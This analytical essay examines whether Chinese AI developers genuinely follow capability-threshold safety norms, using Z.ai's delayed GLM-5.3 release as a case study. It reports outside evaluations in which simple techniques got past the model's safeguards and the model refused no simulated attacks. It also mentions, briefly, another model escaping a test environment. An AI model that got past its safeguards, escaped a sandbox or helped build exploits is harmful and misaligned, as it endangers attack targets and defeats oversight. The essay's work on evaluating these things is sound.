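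The tabloid therefore rejects this proposal and its author but does not address the threshold norm. A call for everyone to slow down is much broader than a rule that a dangerous model must wait for its safeguards. Donald Trump also dismissed the slowdown, so dismissing it is not a specifically Chinese objection to safety frameworks. The foreign ministry was milder than the tabloid. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson criticizing "fear-mongering" and calling for open and inclusive development.

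The complaint was also old. In its 2023 position on global digital governance, China told other states not to misuse security concerns to suppress a rival's legitimate economic and technological growth. Global Times would probably have written something similar about any American proposal that combined safety with export controls.

Localization depends on credible local advocates, and the norm could still lose them. A Chinese scientist who recommends Anthropic's framework now has to explain away the company's chief executive's views on chips. If Chinese readers come to see every American safety measure as containment, they could gradually move from disputing one proposal to disputing whether the norm is valid.

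### The case for growing agreement

On a more hopeful reading, continued meetings between officials matter more than the insults. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape control. It finds similar agreement that someone should test models for these dangers before release.

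China and the United States launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The Straits Times reported that talks on frontier risks were planned for mid-September, shortly before Xi and Trump were to meet on 24 September. The two sides kept those plans through a summer of American embargoes and accusations of model theft, which suggests that each saw some use in the talks.

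Some of GCSP's other evidence is weaker than the piece suggests. It credits the Shanghai AI Laboratory with requiring tests before release, but the laboratory's framework does not bind any developer. A protocol against terrorists might also consist of customer checks or shared intelligence, with no thresholds. Bessent is also awkward to cite as evidence of convergence because, according to Hu, he said around the start of July that the biggest risk America faced in AI was a Chinese lead, ahead of safety or unemployment.

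Observers at Shanghai's AI conference in July disagreed about how far Chinese thinking on safety had moved. In Graylin and colleagues' account, Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of Chinese institutions that can test frontier models. Graylin found that the laboratories still treated safety mainly as compliance, and expected talks about loss of control to make less progress than talks about criminals and terrorists. Both may be right, since institutes and companies have different jobs.

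Several people in the laboratories told Graylin that if America cared about safety it would sell China more chips, because developers short of computing power skimp on testing. This is partly true, but a company that wants chips would have reason to say it anyway. More computing power would also let the same developers train more dangerous models, and nothing obliges them to use the extra for testing.

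Countries may agree on how to test models sooner than they agree on when to stop. In July, at a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, CAICT launched an international initiative to pool methods of evaluating models. China had also preferred that agency as a venue for internet standards. Several Chinese participants in Shanghai also volunteered support for an international evaluation standard modeled on nuclear safeguards, though they doubted that the United States would honor an agreement.

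A proposal at the same conference offered a way around that distrust, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between the American and Soviet navies while they remained adversaries. The AI version would start with a shared list of what counts as an incident, a common reporting format, and thresholds for deciding which reports are urgent. The two governments could take part without accepting each other's laws or Anthropic's opinion of the Chinese Communist Party.

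## What each account predicts about later behavior

In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US government might learn through such a channel that a Chinese developer had held back a model. It probably wouldn't learn why, and the reason affects what the developer will do next time. A company that thought its model was dangerous will probably hold back the next dangerous one too, but a company that wanted to please a ministry or a chip supplier may not.

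The table gives predictions for a developer that has already adopted a capability-threshold framework. Accounts marked with an asterisk in the same row predict the same main behavior.

| Situation | Internalization: accepts the norm | Strategic mimicry: wants the appearance | Localization: rebuilt the norm around local ones | Conditionality: adopted it for a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold | Withholds it at home and abroad until safeguards are ready* | Releases it on schedule and publishes no result for that threshold | Withholds it* and reports the finding to a domestic regulator | Withholds it only if whoever gives the reward sees the test results |
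| Compliance would cost market share | Accepts the loss and asks for rules that bind its rivals | Releases the model* and leaves the framework online | Holds back if the regulator holds back domestic rivals too | Releases the model* once lost sales exceed the reward |
| Outside attention fades | Keeps testing* | Stops updating the framework and leaves safety jobs unfilled | Keeps testing* and reports mainly to domestic bodies | Keeps testing* while the reward depends on it |
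| A Western originator weakens its framework | Keeps its own threshold* and explains why | Copies the weaker wording at its next revision | Keeps its threshold* because domestic rules refer to it | Keeps its threshold* until the reward's terms change |
| A reward is granted for good or withdrawn | Changes nothing* | Stops updating the framework in either case | Changes nothing* | Cuts testing and safeguards in either case |
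| Domestic authorities change priorities | Keeps testing for the old dangers at its own expense | Adopts the new official vocabulary* but runs the same tests | Adopts the new vocabulary* and changes its tests to match | Keeps the framework while the foreign reward continues |

A company that only mimics safety commitments will stop testing once public attention fades, but one that continues is not necessarily sincere. It may be testing because it wants chips, and inspectors may keep checking the terms of its chip license long after journalists have lost interest.

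The prediction about a weakened Western framework is the least firm, because a sincere developer might also weaken its own promise if it were persuaded by Anthropic's argument that pausing alone lets careless rivals set the pace. It should then be able to explain its reasons, and it would have no reason to change parts of its framework that the argument does not affect. A mimic would be more likely to copy the whole revision.

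Conditionality predicts that a developer will relax its safety practices once a reward is permanent, because good behavior no longer affects whether it gets the reward. The European Union's experience suggests this may not happen quickly. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that the Central and Eastern European countries that joined in 2004 broke EU law less often in their first years of membership than nearly all the older members did. The EU could still take them to court, and they had built offices to carry out its rules. G42 might likewise keep its governance board even when doing so no longer helps it win a reward.

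Permanent rewards are also rare in the chip trade, since a data center needs new chips every few years. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a 2025 Biden administration rule that would have let companies in countries such as the UAE import more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but any supplier that reviews each new order can keep enforcing its conditions. Safeguards would then be more likely to lapse after a company found another supplier than after it received a large delivery.

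### One behavior, several explanations

The asterisks mark cases of observational equivalence, in which rival explanations predict the same behavior and observing it cannot separate them. The reason is simple arithmetic. For two accounts A and B,

odds of A over B afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation under A ÷ chance under B).

If a delayed release is 80% likely under both internalization and mimicry, seeing one doesn't change the odds between them. If continued testing after attention fades is 90% likely under internalization but 30% likely under mimicry, seeing it triples the odds of internalization.

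Withheld model weights are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a Chinese developer sells access to a new model through its website but does not let anyone download the weights. It may have found a dangerous capability and be working on safeguards, or it may be obeying a trade rule. It may also want customers to pay, which they are less likely to do if a rival can host the same model for less. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 appear to make the trade explanation much more plausible than before, but what they cover weakens that explanation.

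### China's export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding forty technologies to the catalog of those whose export is banned or requires a license. Twenty-three concern AI, five biomedicine and twelve solar power. The new catalog was a draft, open for comment until 15 November. But the announcement also created a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, which applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalog takes effect.

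Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. This also applies to exports that had begun but were not finished. Exporters must report mainly who is sending what to whom, for what purpose and at what price. The announcement does not require tests of dangerous capabilities.

Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the numerical limits for large models come from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model exceeds the limits if it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Models trained on what China classes as "important data" face restrictions whatever their size, and those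 trained on "core data" face a ban. Agents and AI chip designs have separate limits.

How a model leaves the country makes a great difference, as Xinhua reported from the ministry's explanation.

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access to a restricted model through an API (a connection for other software), a website or an app | Outside the controls |
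| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted technology | Automatic license, issued almost on filing |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| Restricted model installed locally for a foreign customer | Counts as a technology export that needs a license |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
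| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Banned |

The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. It said terrorists or other hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting that technology depends on a dangerous capability, so part of the catalog resembles a safety threshold.

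A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous after ten better models have appeared, but it would no longer be in the global top ten. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalog once they are no longer advanced, according to the question-and-answer statement published by CCTV News. This makes sense for protecting a technological lead but not for preventing misuse. Officials and experts in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentioned protecting core technologies alongside national security.

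CSIS notes that the Biden trade rule also used 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier that the rule was meant to keep other countries from reaching.

The export controls also do not stop a developer from selling a dangerous model in China, or foreigners from using it through an API. Open release gets almost immediate approval unless the technology is banned. Under the criterion for the core of the threshold norm, a finding about a model's capabilities can block its export in a few cases but not its release in China.

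Enough detail should therefore make it possible to tell the three explanations for withheld weights apart. A developer following a safety threshold would also withhold the weights from domestic customers, and would restrict its API if the API's safeguards were not ready. A developer constrained by the trade rule could keep selling API access everywhere and could give the weights to a customer in Shenzhen. A developer with a commercial plan would probably release the weights once it had a better model to sell, even if no safeguard had improved.

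In practice, the trade rule is a weak excuse for keeping weights private. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within about a week and gained permission for open release and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers only some of its recent and forthcoming models, so outsiders can't tell whether MiniMax failed to get approval for a missing model or never asked for it. Registration also has commercial value. An analyst in the same report expected it to reassure foreign customers who had worried about whether Chinese models were legally safe to use.

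Informal pressure complicates this further. According to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the limits might cover models with downloadable weights, and that officials were considering making leaks of proprietary model technology a national security offense. A developer that withheld weights in August, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, may therefore have been responding to an informal request or anticipating a rule. The government's motives were also mixed. The research firm Trivium China described Beijing that summer as trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and control over the technology.

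The cause of a company's behavior can be similarly hard to identify in the United States. RANE reports that Washington's June order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got past the guardrails of one of them. A customer in Paris who lost access did so because of a trade rule with a safety motive, but Anthropic also had its own safety framework. Had the order been secret, the customer could easily have thought the framework was the cause.

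### Would they have done it anyway?

A developer may keep a promise for reasons other than having made it. Scholars of treaties have argued about this problem for decades, and one of their best test cases is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose such restrictions.

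Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected selection, meaning that the countries that signed would have behaved the same way anyway. Some of their reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to observe and so are missing from ordinary statistical comparisons. Using a model that allowed for such hidden factors, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain countries' behavior.

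An example with invented numbers shows how large the illusion can be. Forty developers are asked to sign a pledge to test their models before release. Twenty are careful and would test with or without the pledge, while the other twenty are careless and wouldn't test even if they signed. Sixteen of the careful developers and four of the careless ones sign.

| | Developers | Number that test | Share |
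|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Did not sign | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The pledge seems to raise testing by 60 percentage points, but it has not changed any developer's behavior. Comparing each developer before and after signing would show this. That comparison would not help, however, if new managers made a company more careful and also decided to sign, because the managers would then have caused the improvement seen around the time of signing.

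In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein by comparing countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, and still found that acceptance had an effect. Commitments can therefore change behavior despite selection, but researchers need a good comparison before crediting a commitment with the change.

Good comparisons are scarce in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks months before they signed at Seoul, so signing cannot have caused those frameworks. Signing is more likely to have influenced G42, which published its framework afterward and just before the deadline. The Chinese cases show the opposite of what we would expect if signing led companies to publish. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed and had no framework on METR's list, while DeepSeek did not sign and later released a policy. Four companies are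 far too few to conclude that signing does harm.

The other difficulty is that a promise may require very little. Nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 150 miles an hour, but that would not show how law-abiding they were. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument about treaties. It defines the depth of an agreement as how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow agreement shows only that it required little. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

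China's industry pledge requires little of many signatories beyond what they would do anyway. Qi An-Xin, a cybersecurity company, would likely employ people who find security holes without a pledge. A survey reporting that nearly all signatories had safety teams would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

A threshold framework requires more of a developer as its models become more capable, even if nobody edits the text. A developer whose models are far below every threshold has to do little beyond some testing and paperwork. When a model reaches a threshold, the same document may require the developer to give up months of sales. G42 could therefore fully comply with its commitments for years by building only small models.

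If the argument about enforcement is right, developers should be most likely to break or rewrite their promises shortly before keeping them becomes burdensome. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unconditional promise to pause fits this prediction. It does not show that the company had been insincere, since no outside body could make its rivals pause too.

### Ratifying without intending to comply

Governments often sign human-rights treaties they don't plan to follow. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on subjects such as torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified treaties generally treated people better than those that had not. But after accounting for other influences on a country's record, Hathaway found that ratification often went with worse behavior than expected. One explanation was that ratifying is an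 easy way to express support for a norm and can relieve pressure for real change.

This result depends on how observers score abuses. Fariss (2018) argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights Treaty Ratification and Compliance* that monitors have become stricter and better informed, which makes governments look worse than they would have by the old standards. After adjusting for this, he found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better behavior. The same problem could affect the Future of Life Institute's grades. Zhipu's drop from a D to a D- might reflect worse practice, stricter reviewers or a different panel.

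*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) offers a more hopeful account. It distinguishes governments that ratify sincerely from those that ratify strategically, to avoid criticism, without expecting to comply. It also identifies "false negatives", governments that share a treaty's values but don't ratify, perhaps because of how their legal systems work. A strategic ratifier can still end up constrained, because a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to use in court and help citizens organize. Simmons found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them.

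Hathaway's warning applies fairly well to companies. A developer can sign a pledge, get a day of good publicity and find that customers stop asking about safety. The idea of false negatives is also useful because it describes a developer that tests carefully but doesn't sign a pledge. DeepSeek joined China's industry pledge but not the Seoul commitments, so it may be a false negative for Seoul. Outsiders know too little about its private tests to say.

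Simmons's mechanism carries over less well. A prisoner tortured by police may have a claim under domestic law, but someone who might die in a future pandemic has no obvious way to sue a company over a voluntary framework. The closest substitutes for such plaintiffs are employees who object, large customers who write safety terms into contracts, and regulators who can punish misleading claims to consumers or investors. These groups could have some influence in the United States, but Chinese companies operate in a stable autocracy, where Simmons would expect citizens to have the least influence. A Chinese ministry could still copy a company's promise into a binding rule, and this would be faster than a lawsuit.

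Treaty researchers also had decades of records from well over a hundred countries, while the threshold norm is about three years old and concerns at most a few dozen developers. The human-rights findings are more useful for forming hypotheses about how companies will behave than for predicting it.

### Where to look for better evidence

The most useful fact to establish about a withheld model is who cannot get it. A researcher could try to buy access from inside and outside China, check whether domestic customers have the weights, and test whether the API refuses dangerous requests. Much of this needs only accounts in two countries and a modest budget. The commerce ministry's register would show whether an export application was pending, but it is for government use. Developers could publish their own registrations, as they already do when the news is favorable.

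An observer could tell a safety decision from an explanation invented afterward by the order of events inside the company. The observer would want to know when the worrying test result came in, when someone decided to delay, and when the safeguards passed their own tests. DeepSeek's approval procedure may produce such records, and G42 promised yearly outside reviews that could examine records of this kind. Z.ai and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong, could use their reports to investors to explain major delays. A dated system card would be a start, although most of the Chinese test results that SemiAnalysis found appeared after launch.

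The best evidence on conditionality would come from comparing G42's testing before and after a change in its access to chips. Microsoft and the US Commerce Department know what they required of G42, and a congressional committee could ask them. Test logs, staffing and G42's promised transparency reports would then show whether the testing continued after the requirement ended. If it did, somebody at G42 had probably come to value the testing for other reasons.

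Revisions are the easiest evidence to collect, because anyone can save each version of a framework, in Chinese or Arabic as well as English, and compare it with what Anthropic and OpenAI changed in the preceding months. A company that repeatedly copies their weaker wording, including parts that make no sense for its own products, is probably a mimic. DeepSeek's policy is too new for this test, but researchers will need a copy of the current version to compare with the first revision.

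## Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 as a test

In August 2026 Z.ai, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, had a model, GLM-5.3, that was unusually good at attacking software. It delayed its usual open release, keeping the weights private for about two weeks before letting anyone download them. The case is useful because Z.ai had to give something up to be cautious, and because outsiders could test the model after its release.

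### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The same day, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would release the model publicly in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. A news article reposted by traeai quotes Z.ai's explanation that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", meaning they could help attackers as well as defenders. Selected security partners would get the model first, in controlled settings.

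Z.ai had reason to be careful. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws in code, it reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations may use. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. But Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored only 24.4%, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

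In the card, Z.ai lists this ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Yet Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai almost certainly expected the model to improve at this, even if the speed was a surprise.

Z.ai said it had added several protections: it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train the model to reject malicious tasks, and offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. It had also tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi Xin. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that these trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.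 The results are good evidence that the model can help defenders, but they provide little evidence about whether it would refuse an attacker's requests.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier delay that a Chinese lab had publicly justified on safety grounds. He told Reuters that Z.ai's delay showed Chinese developers of open models were getting more sophisticated about managing risk.

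Chinese developers had released a model's weights after the model itself before, but the reason Z.ai gave was new. Z.ai's paying subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, according to TensorFeed, and the weights followed on 16 June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that Moonshot had also announced a later date for the weights of Kimi K3. The wait for GLM-5.3 was two weeks, compared with three days for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai limited early access to selected partners instead of selling it to subscribers. Both differences make an ordinary commercial delay less likely.

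Later reports agree that Z.ai released the model in August after a two-week delay, so the weights came out on or very close to 28 August, when the two weeks ended. Z.ai had already acknowledged that once they were released, it would have no control over how people modified or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organizations register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

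### What outside testers found

Four organizations tested GLM-5.3 over the next two months, and three of them used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model writes attack code and submits it to a tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points. An attack earns all 16 if it makes V8 run whatever code the attacker chooses.

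The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

Anthropic followed with test results on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model older than Mythos 5. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously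 unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested the officially released version on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex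 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute published the last of the four on 30 October, after correcting a test setup that had understated GLM-5.3's ability. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 initially averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

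A developer that relied on the first run would have concluded that its new model was less dangerous than the old one. This is a practical problem for any capability threshold, because a dangerous model can score well below the threshold if the test is badly configured.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries at each task | About 9.8 of 16 points | |
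| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | 100 tasks in open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| Anthropic | Simulated attempts to get past safeguards | 64% to 100% succeeded | Safeguarded Claude models: none succeeded |
| Irregular | 13 multistage attacks | Completed 3, refused none | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar assessment |
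| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one try at each task | 8.34 of 16 points | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open ones as reckless. Still, its findings about what GLM-5.3 can do are fairly safe to accept, because two government institutes got similar results. Z.ai's own score works out to about 8.70 points, between the Japanese and American figures, so Z.ai does not seem to have exaggerated either.

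Anthropic's finding about safeguards has less independent support. Irregular's test is consistent with it, but Z.ai designed the safeguards to permit authorized security testing, and a simulated network could reasonably count as that. Still, Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that versions with the protections removed were already circulating online, which also suggests that the safeguards were weak. Z.ai had little excuse for not knowing about the problem, since CAISI (2026) had finished an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

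The explanation is probably partly technical. Z.ai's screening and monitoring work only on the version it hosts, so the only safeguard in a downloaded copy is its training to refuse, the layer that Irregular and other outsiders could test.

It is unclear how much harm has followed. The Japanese institute tested V8 on its own, without the other defenses of a real browser, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included solutions to known flaws. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October. That is somewhat reassuring, but five or six weeks is a short time, and attackers don't usually reveal which tools they used.

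### A delay without a threshold

Z.ai had not published a threshold for delaying a release before it delayed GLM-5.3. The Future of Life Institute had found no safety framework from the company that June, and the model card reports no safety tests and names no dangerous capability that would delay a release. Nobody outside Z.ai can therefore say what the company found in early August or what level would have been too low to delay the release.

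A developer with a cyber threshold might have written in the spring that it would keep any model able to build complete browser exploits private until, for example, outside testers had tried and failed to misuse it. That developer would have known what to do even if its model improved surprisingly quickly, whereas Z.ai was surprised by its model's progress and had to improvise.

Z.ai also announced roughly when the delay would end before it had finished the assessments. It might have extended the delay if the results had been bad enough. But it never said what would count as a bad result, and it evidently didn't consider weak safeguards enough reason to postpone the release again, so it seems to have allowed two weeks for the safeguards whether or not they would be ready.

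Even so, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of a finding about its capabilities, and said so publicly. That is closer to the core of the norm than anything in China's industry pledge.

### Conviction, display or a Chinese version

If Z.ai had internalized the norm, it would have held the model back because it thought an immediate release was wrong. The delay fits this explanation. So does Z.ai's admission that it could not control the model after release, since a company that cared only about appearances had no need to draw attention to that.

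The obvious objection is that Z.ai released the weights even though it knew the most important protections would not come with them. One could reply that Z.ai sincerely thinks open access makes everyone safer, as its founder has argued, and delayed the release only to give defenders a head start. But software makers commonly get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so two weeks was rather short for more than two thousand flaws. And if Z.ai thinks that even its most dangerous models should eventually be public, it has internalized a different norm.

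Strategic mimicry explains the release more easily. Baptista and Chen point out that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos. Calling a model too dangerous to release immediately is also good advertising when anyone can download it for free two weeks later. By waiting those two weeks, Z.ai got the comparison with Anthropic, favorable comments from a safety researcher, and headlines about the model's hacking scores.

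Hardly anyone was demanding a delay, which counts against this reading. No Chinese lab had delayed a release on these grounds, and Z.ai's foreign users like the company because its models are open and cheap. A company seeking credit with safety advocates could have published its overdue framework instead, without keeping customers waiting.

Wagner came close to a localization reading when he described the launch as a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset. On this account, Z.ai grafted the foreign practice of giving defenders early access onto its existing commitment to open models, with Chinese universities and security firms as partners, and pruned the permanent restrictions. Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield" program to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model for defensive work, which suggests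 the episode was not purely for show.

But localization has to preserve the core of the norm, which is to restrict a dangerous model until it is safe to release. Z.ai may instead have restricted its model briefly before releasing it regardless. It is also doubtful that openness is a local norm in Acharya's sense, since developers in many countries believe in open software and Z.ai uses it to win foreign customers. If Z.ai had delayed the model out of respect for Chinese rules or institutions, there should be some sign that it reported its findings to a regulator, but none has appeared.

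Conditionality has the least evidence behind it. Chinese officials had talked with Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to its best models, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Z.ai might have hoped that a short delay would satisfy one government or the other. However, neither is known to have offered it anything for waiting, and releasing the weights worldwide is hard to reconcile with a request to limit overseas access.

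### Putting numbers on the case

A short calculation can show how far the evidence should move someone who initially considered internalization, localization and mimicry equally likely. It uses invented probabilities, leaves out conditionality, and treats the other three explanations as mutually exclusive, although real companies have mixed motives.

Suppose a delay like Z.ai's had a 60% chance of happening if the company had internalized the norm, 50% if it had localized it and 30% if it was mimicking it. Suppose also that, after such a delay, the chances of a release with weak safeguards were 10%, 40% and 70% respectively. Multiplying the two chances for each account gives the probability of the sequence under that account. Dividing each product by the sum of all three, 0.47, gives the updated weights.

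| | Internalization | Localization | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of the delay | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight after the delay alone | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Chance of then releasing with weak safeguards | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chance of both events | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Weight after both events | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Based on what was known in mid-August, internalization seemed the most likely explanation for the delay, but by the end of September it seemed the least likely by a wide margin. Wagner spoke on the day of the launch, when only the evidence favoring internalization was available.

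Mimicry ranks slightly ahead of localization, but that ranking is fragile. Since no Chinese lab had set an example for Z.ai to copy, one could argue that a mimic had only a 20% chance of delaying. The final weights would then be 0.15 for internalization, 0.50 for localization and 0.35 for mimicry. Localization moves ahead once the chance of a delay under mimicry drops below about 29%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

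The low weight on internalization is more robust. Internalization would become the most likely explanation only if a sincere company had more than a 35% chance of releasing the model with weak safeguards, rather than the assumed 10%. Someone might accept that higher estimate if they thought that refusals were pointless in a downloadable model and that defenders urgently needed it. Someone who distrusted Anthropic's tests might also doubt that the safeguards were weak, and would then have less reason to move away from internalization.

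### Whether other developers followed

One company's delay is not enough to establish a norm, so it matters what other Chinese developers did next. The most relevant case is Moonshot, which later limited the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In one way this goes further than Z.ai did, because the limits remain when somebody downloads the model. Users can try to train the abilities back in, but that takes more work than getting around a refusal.

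It would be a stretch to credit Z.ai with Moonshot's caution or with Alibaba's decision to keep a more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot had its own embarrassment that summer, when Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment, and in October the government proposed banning exports of technology that generates malicious code. Either could have persuaded Moonshot to be careful. Alibaba may simply want people to pay for the more powerful version.

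ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is even weaker evidence. The company reportedly created it in August, the same month as Z.ai's delay, so planning for it probably began before the delay.

No other Chinese developer is known to have repeated Z.ai's public delay of open weights for a stated safety reason. If one does, it would help to know whether it cites Z.ai. It would be even more informative if a company released a similarly capable model without delay and Chinese customers, officials or rivals asked why it hadn't waited.

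DeepSeek could be the next case. If it delays a model, outsiders will be able to compare the delay with its December policy. They could not do this for Z.ai's delay because the company gave them only a date.
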